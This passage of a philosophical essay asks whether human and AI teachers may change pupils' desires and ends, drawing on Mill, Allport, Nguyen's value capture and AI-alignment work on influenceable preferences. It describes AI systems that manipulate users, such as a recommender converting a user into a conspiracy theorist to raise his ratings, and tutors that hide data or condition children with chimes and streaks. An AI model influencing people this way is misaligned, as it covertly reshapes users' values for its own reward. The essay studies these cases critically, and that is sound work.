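To apply the test to the Oxford novices, a researcher would have to serve each of them the same unmarked wines before and after the course and tell her each time how old, oaky and acidic they were. New information about the wines could not then explain any change in how much she liked them. Nobody seems to have tried this. If the novices came to like the wines through exposure or company, their teachers broke the rule, but if they had only begun to notice more, it is unclear whether the teachers broke it.

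The Bohlen–Pierce listeners heard the melodies but were given no other information about them. If they later chose the ones they had come to like, the change would probably fail the test, though some of their pleasure may have come from predicting how a melody would end, which is close to a belief. Jane poses a different problem because she enrolled to care more about music, and a teacher who followed the rule strictly would have to refuse her.

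MacIntyre's chess teacher sets out to break the rule, because he hopes the child will come to want chess for its own sake. The coaches in Bangladesh broke it unknowingly if their pupils chose riskier lotteries because they minded risk less, rather than because they understood the odds better.

The judges who ruled against regulators more often after their economics course pass the test if they had only learned what regulations cost, but not if they had always known the cost and now let it decide the case. Judge Carter's remark about the price of social goods could mean that he had learned something new or that a fact he already knew had begun to matter to him.

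### What the rule still forbids

The best defence of the rule is that it forbids some methods teachers should avoid. A wine teacher may not get her pupil to enjoy a dull bottle by claiming it won a gold medal, because the pupil would be acting on a false belief. Nor may a teacher condition a pupil. Handing out chocolate at the same moment in every symphony might make the music pleasant, much as caffeine can make a bitter taste pleasant, but the pupil would have learned nothing about music. The same objection applies to an AI teacher that plays a cheerful chime whenever a child opens the chess program, if the purpose is to make opening it feel good. If "desire" has its ordinary meaning, the rule also forbids turning anyone into an addict.

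A pupil can check information but not conditioning. If her instructor says the north slope is quiet in the morning, she can go and look, and change her plans if he is wrong. She can't check whether a chime is accurate. This is a good reason for teachers to prefer changing beliefs where they can, even if other kinds of influence are sometimes acceptable.

The ban on conditioning is harder to keep than it looks because, on Schroeder's account of how ends form, praising pupils for correct answers also conditions them. Praise is partly information, since a pupil learns from it that her answer was good. But she may learn just as much from an AI teacher's badge, so this may not be a reason to treat praise differently.

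The ban on false information also leaves a teacher free to steer pupils by choosing which truths they hear, as Manne reportedly did when he assigned his lecturers' topics.

The rule is therefore useful for forbidding teachers to deceive or condition their pupils, but it doesn't mark the boundary of teaching. No teacher can break it if we define desires as abstractly as Stigler and Becker do, but under the ordinary definition, people who train perception or skill will often break it without meaning to, and some of their pupils will be glad. The designer of an AI chess teacher can check that the program gives pupils accurate information and can leave out rewards whose only purpose is to make playing feel good, but she can't honestly promise parents that their children will want the same things at the end of the course.

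## Can a teacher change means and leave ends alone?

A designer who can't promise parents that their children will want the same things after a chess course might still promise to change only how the children pursue their goals, not what they want for its own sake. Under this rule, a teacher may give a pupil any number of instrumental goals, as long as each serves a terminal goal the pupil already had.

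A piano teacher keeps the rule if he gets a pupil to want to practise scales because they will help her play the pieces she loves, but breaks it if she comes to want scales for themselves. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether she would give up scales if they stopped helping. If she would, she wanted them only as a means. This is Chapman and Gneezy's button test in reverse. The rule is hard to follow because something wanted as a means can come to be wanted for itself.

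### How means turn into ends

John Stuart Mill writes in "Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible", the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it buys, but it so regularly brings them things they want that some come to want it for itself.

Mill believed that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, and a miser who won't spend his money looks like a counterexample. Mill answers that happiness has parts, such as music and health, and that people want each part for its own sake. Virtue can become a part of happiness, though it isn't one at first. For example, a shopkeeper might start being honest because it is good for business and end up caring about honesty for its own sake.

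If happiness is the only end the rule protects, no teacher can break the rule. A pupil who has come to love chess, money or gambling still wants to be happy, just as a listener in Stigler and Becker's theory still has her old utility function. The rule therefore has to protect the parts of happiness too, and on Mill's account a new part can form through repeated association, without anyone intending it.

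Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, explained adult motives without assuming a single ultimate end. Many psychologists of his time traced every adult motive to a few instincts or needs, and might have explained a concert artist's devotion to music as a need to assert himself. Allport thought that motives grow out of earlier ones but then stop depending on them, as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed, and he called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though his security and other people's praise no longer depend on his high standards. Those standards may even cost him money when everyone else is building quickly and badly. Another example is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

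The workman may have motives that Allport doesn't mention, such as avoiding the shame of bad work. Some of Allport's other evidence is about habit. Rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one, but this hardly shows that they had come to value the longer path for itself. He also uses functional autonomy to explain phobias and compulsions, so a motive can persist after its original purpose is gone without becoming something the person values.

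The psychologist William McDougall had raised an awkward question for theories like this one. If practice turns means into ends, why aren't people most devoted to what they have practised most, such as walking and getting dressed? Allport answered that this happens only with skills a person is still perfecting. A learner driver is eager to master the car, but once driving becomes automatic, he does it to get somewhere. Nobody perfects an art or a science, so an interest in one can last a lifetime.

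Allport's answer has exceptions because, as he admits in a footnote, some people simply like going for walks. But it may explain why it is easier for a driving school than for a piano teacher to leave pupils' ends alone.

### An experiment with a tile and a space bar

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people experience an activity as an end when they stop perceiving it as separate from its goal. They call this means-ends fusion and treat it as a matter of degree. According to their theory, four things strengthen it:

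- The activity and the goal repeatedly occur together.
- The connection between them is unique, so that the activity serves that goal and no other.
- The activity resembles the goal.
- The activity achieves the goal quickly.

In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a research review, Fishbach and Woolley say that an intrinsically motivated person finds it strange to be asked why she is doing the activity. Someone out for a stroll, for example, may have no purpose beyond the walk. The review also argues that the content of the activity doesn't determine whether the motivation is intrinsic. A gambler can be absorbed in winning money, while an employee who takes a difficult course only to get promoted is not absorbed in learning.

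This theory may explain why rewards sometimes strengthen an interest and sometimes weaken it. Fishbach and Woolley describe a 1973 experiment in which children who liked drawing received an award with a gold star for it. They later drew less when they no longer expected an award. According to the fusion account, the award gave drawing a second purpose and weakened its connection with the first. Yet in *It's about time* (2018), Woolley and Fishbach found that people became more interested in a task if they received a bonus sooner rather than later. MacIntyre's candy might therefore have discouraged a child who already enjoyed chess, but his pupil had no interest in chess to begin with.

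In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) expressed fusion as a quantity they could vary. In their main experiments, players tried to press the space bar before a grey tile vanished from the screen. If they pressed it in time, the tile changed colour. Players then won either ten cents or nothing, and pressing in time made winning more likely.

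The researchers secretly controlled the hits. Some tiles vanished after a quarter of a second, which is too fast for almost anyone, and others after three-quarters of a second, which is easy. They also controlled how much a hit mattered. They measured the link between the means M (hitting the tile) and the end E (winning the money) by mutual information, which one can write as:

I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

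H(E) is the player's uncertainty about winning before she sees whether she hit the tile, and H(E | M) is her average uncertainty afterwards. An even chance of winning is one bit of uncertainty. The table gives the values for three versions of the game in which players can hit half the tiles.

| Chance of winning after a hit | Chance of winning after a miss | Average pay per tile | Strength of the link |
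|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5 cents | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 5 cents | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 5 cents | 1 bit |

All three versions pay the same, so a player who cared only about the money would have no reason to prefer one. In the first two experiments, 614 people each played two versions, with 50 tiles per version. They said they were more absorbed when the link was stronger. Players in the second experiment also tended to choose the version with the stronger link when asked which they would rather play again, though they did not rate it as significantly more enjoyable.

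In a third experiment, a version of the game in which half the misses cost two cents absorbed people more than one in which misses cost nothing, even though it paid less. Melnikoff and colleagues had predicted this because the possible penalty made the result harder to guess until the colour of the tile settled it. In a fourth experiment, with 941 people, a stronger link made the game more absorbing for players but not for people who only watched.

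These experiments show that a trivial activity can absorb people within minutes, but they don't show that it became an end, because nobody checked whether the players missed the tiles the next day. The players also had hardly anything to learn, so becoming absorbed did not depend on gaining a skill. Melnikoff and colleagues cite slot machines as an example of a very strong link, which suggests that an activity can absorb a person whether or not it is worth caring about.

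### Wanting to win for the sake of the game

In games, people often adopt an end for the sake of the means. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there, because she took up the goal in order to run. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, calls this striving play. A striving player temporarily acquires an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle, while an achievement player wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money. Many people play for both kinds of reason.

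Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He enjoys the games only if he tries wholeheartedly to win, but he has no lasting wish to beat her. He imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could reasonably refuse, since the lessons would make the games one-sided. A coach who saw him chase every ball would naturally conclude that he wanted to win and that lessons would help him do so. The coach could therefore spoil the games even while carefully following the rule to change only a student's means and not his ends.

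Teachers also set temporary goals. A piano teacher might ask a pupil to spend ten minutes playing the left-hand part too quietly for him to hear. She cares about this for ten minutes and then lets it go. In a reply to Nguyen, Camp points out that such "disposable ends" are common outside games, since people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for health or company. A sensible version of the rule has to allow these ends, although they aren't always easy to give up, as Katsafanas found with running.

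It also matters who chooses the games. In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen responds to the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who objects that games give players fixed goals, whereas in life people deliberate about which goals to take on. Nguyen answers that players deliberate when they reflect on which games to play. A pupil who plays only the games her teacher sets has little chance to do this.

### When a score takes over

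A goal that a person adopts for convenience sometimes replaces the one it was supposed to serve. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with a friend because they would not get enough steps on their fitness trackers. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen calls this value capture: someone with rich, subtle or unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. He cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare schools with very different missions, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared,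 most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some were being strategic, because employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder thought a majority cared about the rankings themselves.

In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person still describes her values as she always did, but now uses a number to judge whether she has lived up to them. Suppose a piano pupil practises with an app that scores each performance by the percentage of correct notes. She still says she wants to play well, but she now avoids difficult pieces that would lower her average and considers any performance above 95% a good one. Her teacher could ask about her goals every week and never notice that he had broken the rule against changing them.

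Learners are especially vulnerable to value capture because many have not yet worked out what they value in the activity. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen includes people whose values are still developing among those it can affect.

Nguyen has no objection to using a score under supervision. The pupil could use the percentage to get through a month of practice, then ask herself whether she was enjoying music more, and delete the app if she wasn't. He doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, either. He objects that institutions choose measures that are easy to count and compare, so the measures are unlikely to fit a particular person. In rock climbing, for example, he was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, though other climbers flourish that way. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and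 came home restored and happy.

An AI teacher may need a number to choose its lessons by, but it doesn't have to show pupils that number as a score.

### A pupil who comes to want to play Bach

Climbing harder routes and climbing more elegantly are both ways of climbing well, so Nguyen may have changed his end or only worked out what it was. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in a 1960s paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends", arguing that someone facing a hard choice is often deciding which ends to pursue and how much each matters.

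In the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that much deliberation starts from a vague want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. The difficulty is usually in deciding what would count as an interesting holiday, rather than finding out what would cause one. Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, a person specifies an end by adding details to it, such as where, when and how, so that whatever achieves the detailed version also achieves the original. She chooses the details by how well they fit with her other ends.

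Suppose a woman starts piano lessons at 40 and says she wants to play the piano well. Two years later she practises a Bach fugue every morning and says she wants to play Bach. Her teacher wonders whether he has given her a new end. He can't tell by listening to her practise, because she might sound the same in any of these cases:

- She plays Bach as a means. She has heard that fugues train the hands to move independently, and she would switch to exercises if they worked faster.
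- She has made her old end more definite. Playing fugues is now what she means by playing well, so exercises would be no substitute, but she wouldn't give up the piano for another instrument.
- She has a new end. She would take up the harpsichord to get closer to Bach's music, even if her piano playing suffered.

Richardson's condition supports the view that the student has only made her old end definite, because playing Bach well on the piano is one way of playing the piano well. But the condition is easy to meet, since playing ragtime or Liszt well would also meet it. On her first day, she would have been happy to learn any of them, but now she would be disappointed if her teacher offered only ragtime. She still has the general end of playing the piano well, but she also has a new particular end, because what satisfies her has changed. If Allport is right, her love of Bach may later become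 independent of the piano too, which her teacher could test by offering her a harpsichord.

The pupil with the app also made "playing well" more definite, by taking it to mean 95% of the notes. The two pupils differ in how they reached their new goals and whether they could revise them. Nguyen draws on Millgram's view that people find particular goals by trying them out and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. If the woman has tried ragtime and Liszt, prefers Bach, and would move on if Bach began to bore her, she has probably found an end that suits her.

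Her teacher still greatly influenced the result, because he chose what she tried and in what order. A good teacher leaves room for the pupil's ends to develop differently from his own. Nguyen suspects that the friend who taught him to appreciate jazz would have been very disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

### Why the rule fails

A teacher can't follow the rule without knowing what a pupil wants for its own sake, and behaviour is a poor guide to that. Nguyen plays racquetball as if winning mattered most to him, whether or not it does, and the woman practising her fugue could be doing so for any of several ends. Asking the pupil helps, but if an app has captured her values, she will sincerely report the end she used to have.

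Even if a teacher somehow knew his pupil's ends, he would have to teach badly to avoid changing them. In good lessons, practice regularly leads to success, the pupil quickly finds out how she did, and there is always something left to improve. Kruglanski and colleagues, like Allport, would expect a means to become an end under these conditions. The teacher could reduce the risk by withholding his comments for a week, but few pupils would want him to.

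The rule can also frustrate the ends it is meant to protect. Suppose a man hires a running coach because he wants to be healthy at 70. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* examines a lack of intrinsic motivation as one reason people abandon their resolutions. If the man would give up running unless he enjoyed it for its own sake, his coach can best serve his health by getting him to love running, which the rule forbids.

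The rule is a reasonable default when a pupil wants a limited skill for a definite purpose, as most learner drivers do. It is also a good reason to be careful with scores. But it cannot set the limits of teaching in chess, music or a profession, where people keep improving for years and good teachers can expect some pupils to acquire new ends.

### Protecting only general ends

The best repair is to protect a pupil's ends only at a more general level, and to ask permission before trying to change anything else she wants for its own sake. The piano teacher could first ask the woman what she hopes to get from playing and what she wouldn't give up for it. She might say she wants to make music with friends and keep her weekends free for her children. He could then shape her idea of playing well around Bach, Liszt or ragtime without consulting her about each. He would need her permission to try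 to make her a soloist who practised all Saturday.

This version allows most of the changes that pupils welcome, including those in an aspiring student like Jane, who gave permission when she asked for help to care about music. It still forbids a teacher to let a score crowd out a pupil's friendships. Before Brad enrolled for his grade, his music teacher could have told him that the course turns many students into concert-goers and asked whether he wanted her to try to make him one.

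The repair depends heavily on how general the protected ends are, because ends that are too specific bring back the original rule and ends that are too general protect almost nothing. The judges who took Manne's economics course presumably wanted to decide cases justly both before and after it. An economist could claim to have only helped them specify justice as efficiency, and a socialist could make the same claim about equality. The pupil should choose the level of generality herself, but a beginner often has no settled view about it, and a teacher who helps her form one is already influencing her ends.

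A pupil's permission also justifies less than it seems to. If MacIntyre is right about internal goods, someone who has never played chess can't fully understand what she is agreeing to care about. Nguyen compares consenting to value capture with accepting the licence agreement on a phone, where a person accepts the whole package without control over the details. A teacher can ask again every few months, but by then the lessons have already changed the person answering. An AI teacher could easily ask every pupil every month, but many would probably agree without reading the question.

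Learners would refuse some valuable changes if a teacher asked permission first. A boy whose main aim in life is to be better than everyone else might learn from a chess teacher to enjoy a good game that he loses. If she had asked him at the start whether she could make him care less about winning, he would almost certainly have refused. Under the repaired rule, she must leave his ambition alone, even if he would have been happier without it.

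## Other tests for an AI teacher

AI researchers have proposed judging a teacher by whether the pupil's choices last after the teacher has gone, whether she agreed to change, which of her earlier and later selves approves of the change, or how much she has changed. None of these tests depends on whether the teacher changed a belief, a desire, a means or an end.

An invented case helps to compare the tests. A girl has a free hour every evening and spends it either studying chess endgames or playing five-minute games. Children like her choose study 20% of the time if they have had no teaching, 40% after a year with a human tutor, 45% after a year with AI tutor A, and 75% after a year with AI tutor B. The percentages alone don't show whether B is an inspiring teacher or a manipulative one.

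### Leaving the pupil alone with the choice

*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) defines manipulation for a program that helps people analyse data. Suppose a user wants to predict house prices and has to choose which facts about each house to include. Floor area and number of rooms are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, and including both makes it hard to tell how much either matters. A beginner unaware of this problem will include anything that rises and falls with the price.

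The program can prevent the mistake by never showing him the number of rooms, or it can explain collinearity and show him everything. Either way he may end up with a good model of house prices. Çelikok and colleagues call the hiding manipulative, because he would have built a different model if he had seen all the data. They measure this as follows:

manipulation level = distance between the model the learner ends up with and the model he would now build alone from all the data

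They call the learner "enlightened" when the distance is zero. They prove that a teacher who never brings a learner to this state must either manipulate him or leave him with a worse model than he could have had. If the teacher can bring him there, she can lead him to the best model without manipulating him.

A test of this idea used simulated learners, who chose from ten independent variables and 15 collinear ones. The best choice was all ten and one of the 15, and learners lost a point for each missing or superfluous variable. When only the current data counted, hiding variables was the teacher's best strategy. But on new data with no teacher present, learners who understood collinearity lost 2.18 points on average, while naive learners lost 12.34. When later performance counted as much as the current task, explaining collinearity became the better strategy. No people took part, but school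 pupils did worse after losing access to an unrestricted chatbot, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

This test allows a teacher to change what a pupil prefers. In the model, a learner's inner state includes his preferences among statistical models, and teaching him to avoid those with collinear variables counts as education. To test the chess tutors, a researcher could switch both programs off for a month, offer the children study and quick games side by side, and record what they chose. Suppose B's pupils still study 75% of the time, while A's fall from 45% to 25% because A had been putting study at the top of the menu. By this test, A manipulated its pupils and B did not.

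But thorough indoctrination also passes this test. The uncle who taught his niece to love slot machines passes if she keeps playing without him. Çelikok and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that the teacher knows which model is best. That assumption is more reasonable for data analysis, which often has a right answer, than for a child's free time, because people don't agree on the right way to spend it.

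The test also classes some good teaching as manipulation while it is still under way. By this definition, a coach who keeps complicated openings from a beginner is manipulating her until she can handle them, and MacIntyre's chess teacher is manipulating the child for as long as the child would stop playing without the candy. The test therefore makes more sense at the end of a course than in the middle. To pass it, a tutor would need to schedule periods without its help, record what pupils chose when they had all the options, and tell them what it had been hiding.

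### Asking the pupil

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They count any mental process that makes a person like or dislike something as a preference, including habits and emotional reactions. Like Rawls, they expect skill to affect preferences, but their reason is that people on average prefer activities that are easier for them.

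Franklin and colleagues judge such changes by meta-preferences and by what they call preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference forms. A girl might wish she loved studying but not want a program to condition her to love it with a chime. This distinction suggests a test under which a change is permissible if the pupil wants both the new preference and the method that produces it. Franklin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influence because it keeps a person from correctly understanding why she has a preference. His view allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

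This test can give different results for the same tutor, depending on the pupil. A girl who admires serious players and wants to become one may welcome every change B makes in her. Her friend, who only wants to beat her brother at quick games, may object even to the smaller change A makes. This variation is an advantage if pupils should have a say in what they become, but it means nobody can certify a tutor once for all pupils.

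A pupil's wishes can also conflict. She may love quick games and only faintly wish to be studious. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone has to judge how strong each is. Meta-preferences can also change during lessons. B might first make the girl wish she were a serious player and then help her become one, with her full agreement.

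Even asking her may influence her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. "Would you like to become a serious player?" will probably get more agreement than "May the program make you less keen on quick games?", although both describe B.

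A consent test therefore depends on what the tutor discloses. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, say that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. To judge whether a system is manipulative, they look at three things:

- Incentive: whether changing the person earns the system more reward in training.
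- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning how to change her in order to reach some objective.
- Covertness: how far she is unaware of the specific ways in which it is trying to change her.

A tutor trained to raise exam scores may gain by making pupils keener, so its developer should tell pupils what the training rewarded, which of their habits the tutor tries to change, and how. But openness isn't always enough. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even if the victim recognises it. A message that openly tells a child her 40-day study streak ends tonight may still get her to open the program when she would rather be asleep.

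### Earlier and later selves

A pupil who agreed to lessons may judge them differently a year later because they changed her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and it tries to make the total reward as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

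- Change: the current s and θ, together with the action a, determine how likely each next s and θ is.
- Evaluation: Rθ(s, a, s′) is how good that step is according to a person in cognitive state θ.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and rates the first showing −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later showing 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

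Suppose that on her first day the chess pupil values an evening of quick games at 3 and an evening of study at 1. After a year with B, she values quick games at 1 and study at 4. The table gives the average value per evening according to her first-day self and her later self.

| Teaching | Share of evenings spent studying | Value to her first-day self | Value to her self after tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|
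| None | 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Human tutor | 40% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| AI tutor A | 45% | 2.1 | 2.35 |
| AI tutor B | 75% | 1.5 | 3.25 |

Her two selves rank the four options in opposite orders. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every self the person could become. They compare eight notions of what an aligned system should do in such situations.

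| Notion | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her judgement at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her judgement at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | Her judgement at the start | It can lock her into old preferences or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements she would have had without the system | It gives up on improving her preferences, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
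| Constrained real-time reward | Her judgement at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| Myopic reward | Her judgement of the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan lessons |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her for the worse |
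| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every self she could become | Doing nothing may be the only option that no self rejects |

Real-time reward favours B once the change is complete, since the girl then gets 3.25 from an average evening instead of 2.6. This comparison assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves, which is hard to establish. Final reward favours B even more clearly, and initial reward favours no teaching.

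A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system serving that ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, and he will be miserable.

Pareto unambiguous desirability is their own proposal. It allows a tutor only if every self finds the result at least as good as having no tutor. Among the tutors that qualify, it rules out any tutor if another would be better for one self and no worse for the others. In the example, every tutor fails because the girl's first-day self prefers not to be taught.

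The result changes if she also wants to play better. Suppose that on her first day she would give any of the three courses an extra point per evening for the improvement. The human tutor then scores 3.2 and A scores 3.1, so both beat the 2.6 she gets without teaching. B falls just short at 2.5, but it would pass if she cared slightly more about improving. The result therefore depends on how much a beginner values good chess, and MacIntyre would say a beginner cannot judge its value.

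The same numbers could describe slot machines instead of study. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. Their framework also leaves out a judgment the consent test needs, because a self can evaluate what happens to her but can't directly evaluate a change from one self to another. A wish to become more studious therefore does not appear in the calculation.

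To use this approach, a developer would have to disclose whose judgement the tutor serves, collect pupils' ratings before, during and after the course, and predict who the pupils might have become under other teaching. Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this is known. Even then, a pupil's actual and possible selves disagree, so better measurement wouldn't settle which of them should decide.

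### A limit on how far pupils move

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose a limit on how much. They compare a system with a baseline, which is some other way of treating the same person:

gap at time t = distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline

A system is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a set maximum and the total gap over time stays within a budget. The baseline may be almost no intervention in some settings, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor.

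For the chess pupils, the gap can be measured as the difference in how often they choose study. The table shows this difference at the end of the year, with the maximum set at 10 percentage points.

| Teaching | Share of study | Gap from human tutor | Gap from no teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 points, fails | 0 points, passes |
| Human tutor | 40% | 0 points, passes | 20 points, fails |
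| AI tutor A | 45% | 5 points, passes | 25 points, fails |
| AI tutor B | 75% | 35 points, fails | 55 points, fails |

If the baseline is the human tutor, A passes and B fails. A program that leaves its pupils exactly as they were also fails, because it is 20 points away from the tutor. If the baseline is no teaching, A, B and the human tutor all fail. If the baseline were a demanding coach whose pupils studied 70% of the time, B would pass and A would fail.

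Each tutor has the same effect on its pupils in all these comparisons, so the choice of baseline determines which tutor is acceptable. That choice therefore contains most of the moral judgement about how much a child's tastes should change. The cap only sets how closely a tutor has to follow that judgement. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, distance measure and limits open, and say that such choices reflect normative commitments. They also warn that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose present course includes addiction or discrimination.

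A human tutor is a reasonable starting point, since parents already accept the influence human tutors have on their children. But human teachers differ in how they influence students. If Manne's lecturers were the baseline for an AI economics course, the program would be allowed to push judges about as hard as the lecturers did to rule against regulators.

Comparing averages can hide large effects on particular pupils. If half of A's pupils studied on 90% of evenings and the other half never studied, the average would still be 45%. The cap also doesn't account for the tutor's methods, which matter. A tutor that produced its 5 extra points with a chime would pass as easily as one that used good explanations.

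Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements, which cover some of these gaps:

- Inner coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not strongly regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences should not get worse.
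- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

None of these tests clearly forbids the chime, because it conveys no false fact and a child who now loves endgames may have no regrets. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since B's pupil judges the teaching by the preferences that B gave her.

To show that it met the cap, a developer would need to randomly assign similar children to its tutor, a human tutor and possibly no teaching. The groups would have to be large. If each child made one recorded choice, the gap between A and the human tutor would be uncertain by about 14 points either way with 100 children per group. With 1,000 per group, it would be uncertain by about 4 points, just enough to show that a 5-point gap was under 10. The developer should publish the baseline and the spread of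 results along with the average.

### Tutors that hold pupils back

A strict cap or a cautious notion of alignment can also prevent changes that a pupil would have good reason to welcome. Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, a position summarised in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is good.

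Ammann gives examples of people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he loves it, much as Jane does with classical music. A woman comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. The main difference, Ammann suggests, is how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz after weeks of recommended videos is a harder case, because nobody forced the videos on them but they did not set out to change either.

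By this standard, B's effect could be more legitimate than A's despite being larger. B could give the girl a dial for how much study it suggests, and a researcher could check that turning it down reduces how much she studies. If she sets it to 30% and is back at 75% a month later, she was not in control. The weakness is that B may also have removed her wish to turn the dial. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

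Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations and simulations to study how personal assistants could hold people back. In the model, an assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V and gradually updates it. It also pulls the user towards that record:

change in V due to the assistant = α × (M − V)

Here α is the strength of the pull. Suppose a child's interest in study has risen from 20 to 40 after a visit to a tournament, but her program still records it as 20. If α is 0.25, the program moves her 5 points back towards quick games in one step. Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed pull can keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that a more adaptive assistant may reduce the risk. They assume the pull and have not measured it in pupils. Still, a tutor that keeps offering quick games because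 a child chose them last year is influencing her, even if its designers think it respects her wishes. The tutor should let her see and correct its record of what she likes.

### Published rules

Governments and developers could write any of these tests into their rules. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act that would have banned purposefully manipulative techniques if they impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision and were likely to cause significant harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a distorted preference may lead to harmful behaviour only much later. B would probably be allowed under either version, because few people would call an evening of endgames significant harm.

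Developers also publish rules for their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes what Claude does, but that Claude might not always live up to it. Parents choosing a chess tutor would therefore need results as well as rules. For example, if a developer promised that its tutor wouldn't make children dependent on it, parents could reasonably ask what pupils chose to do during a month without it.
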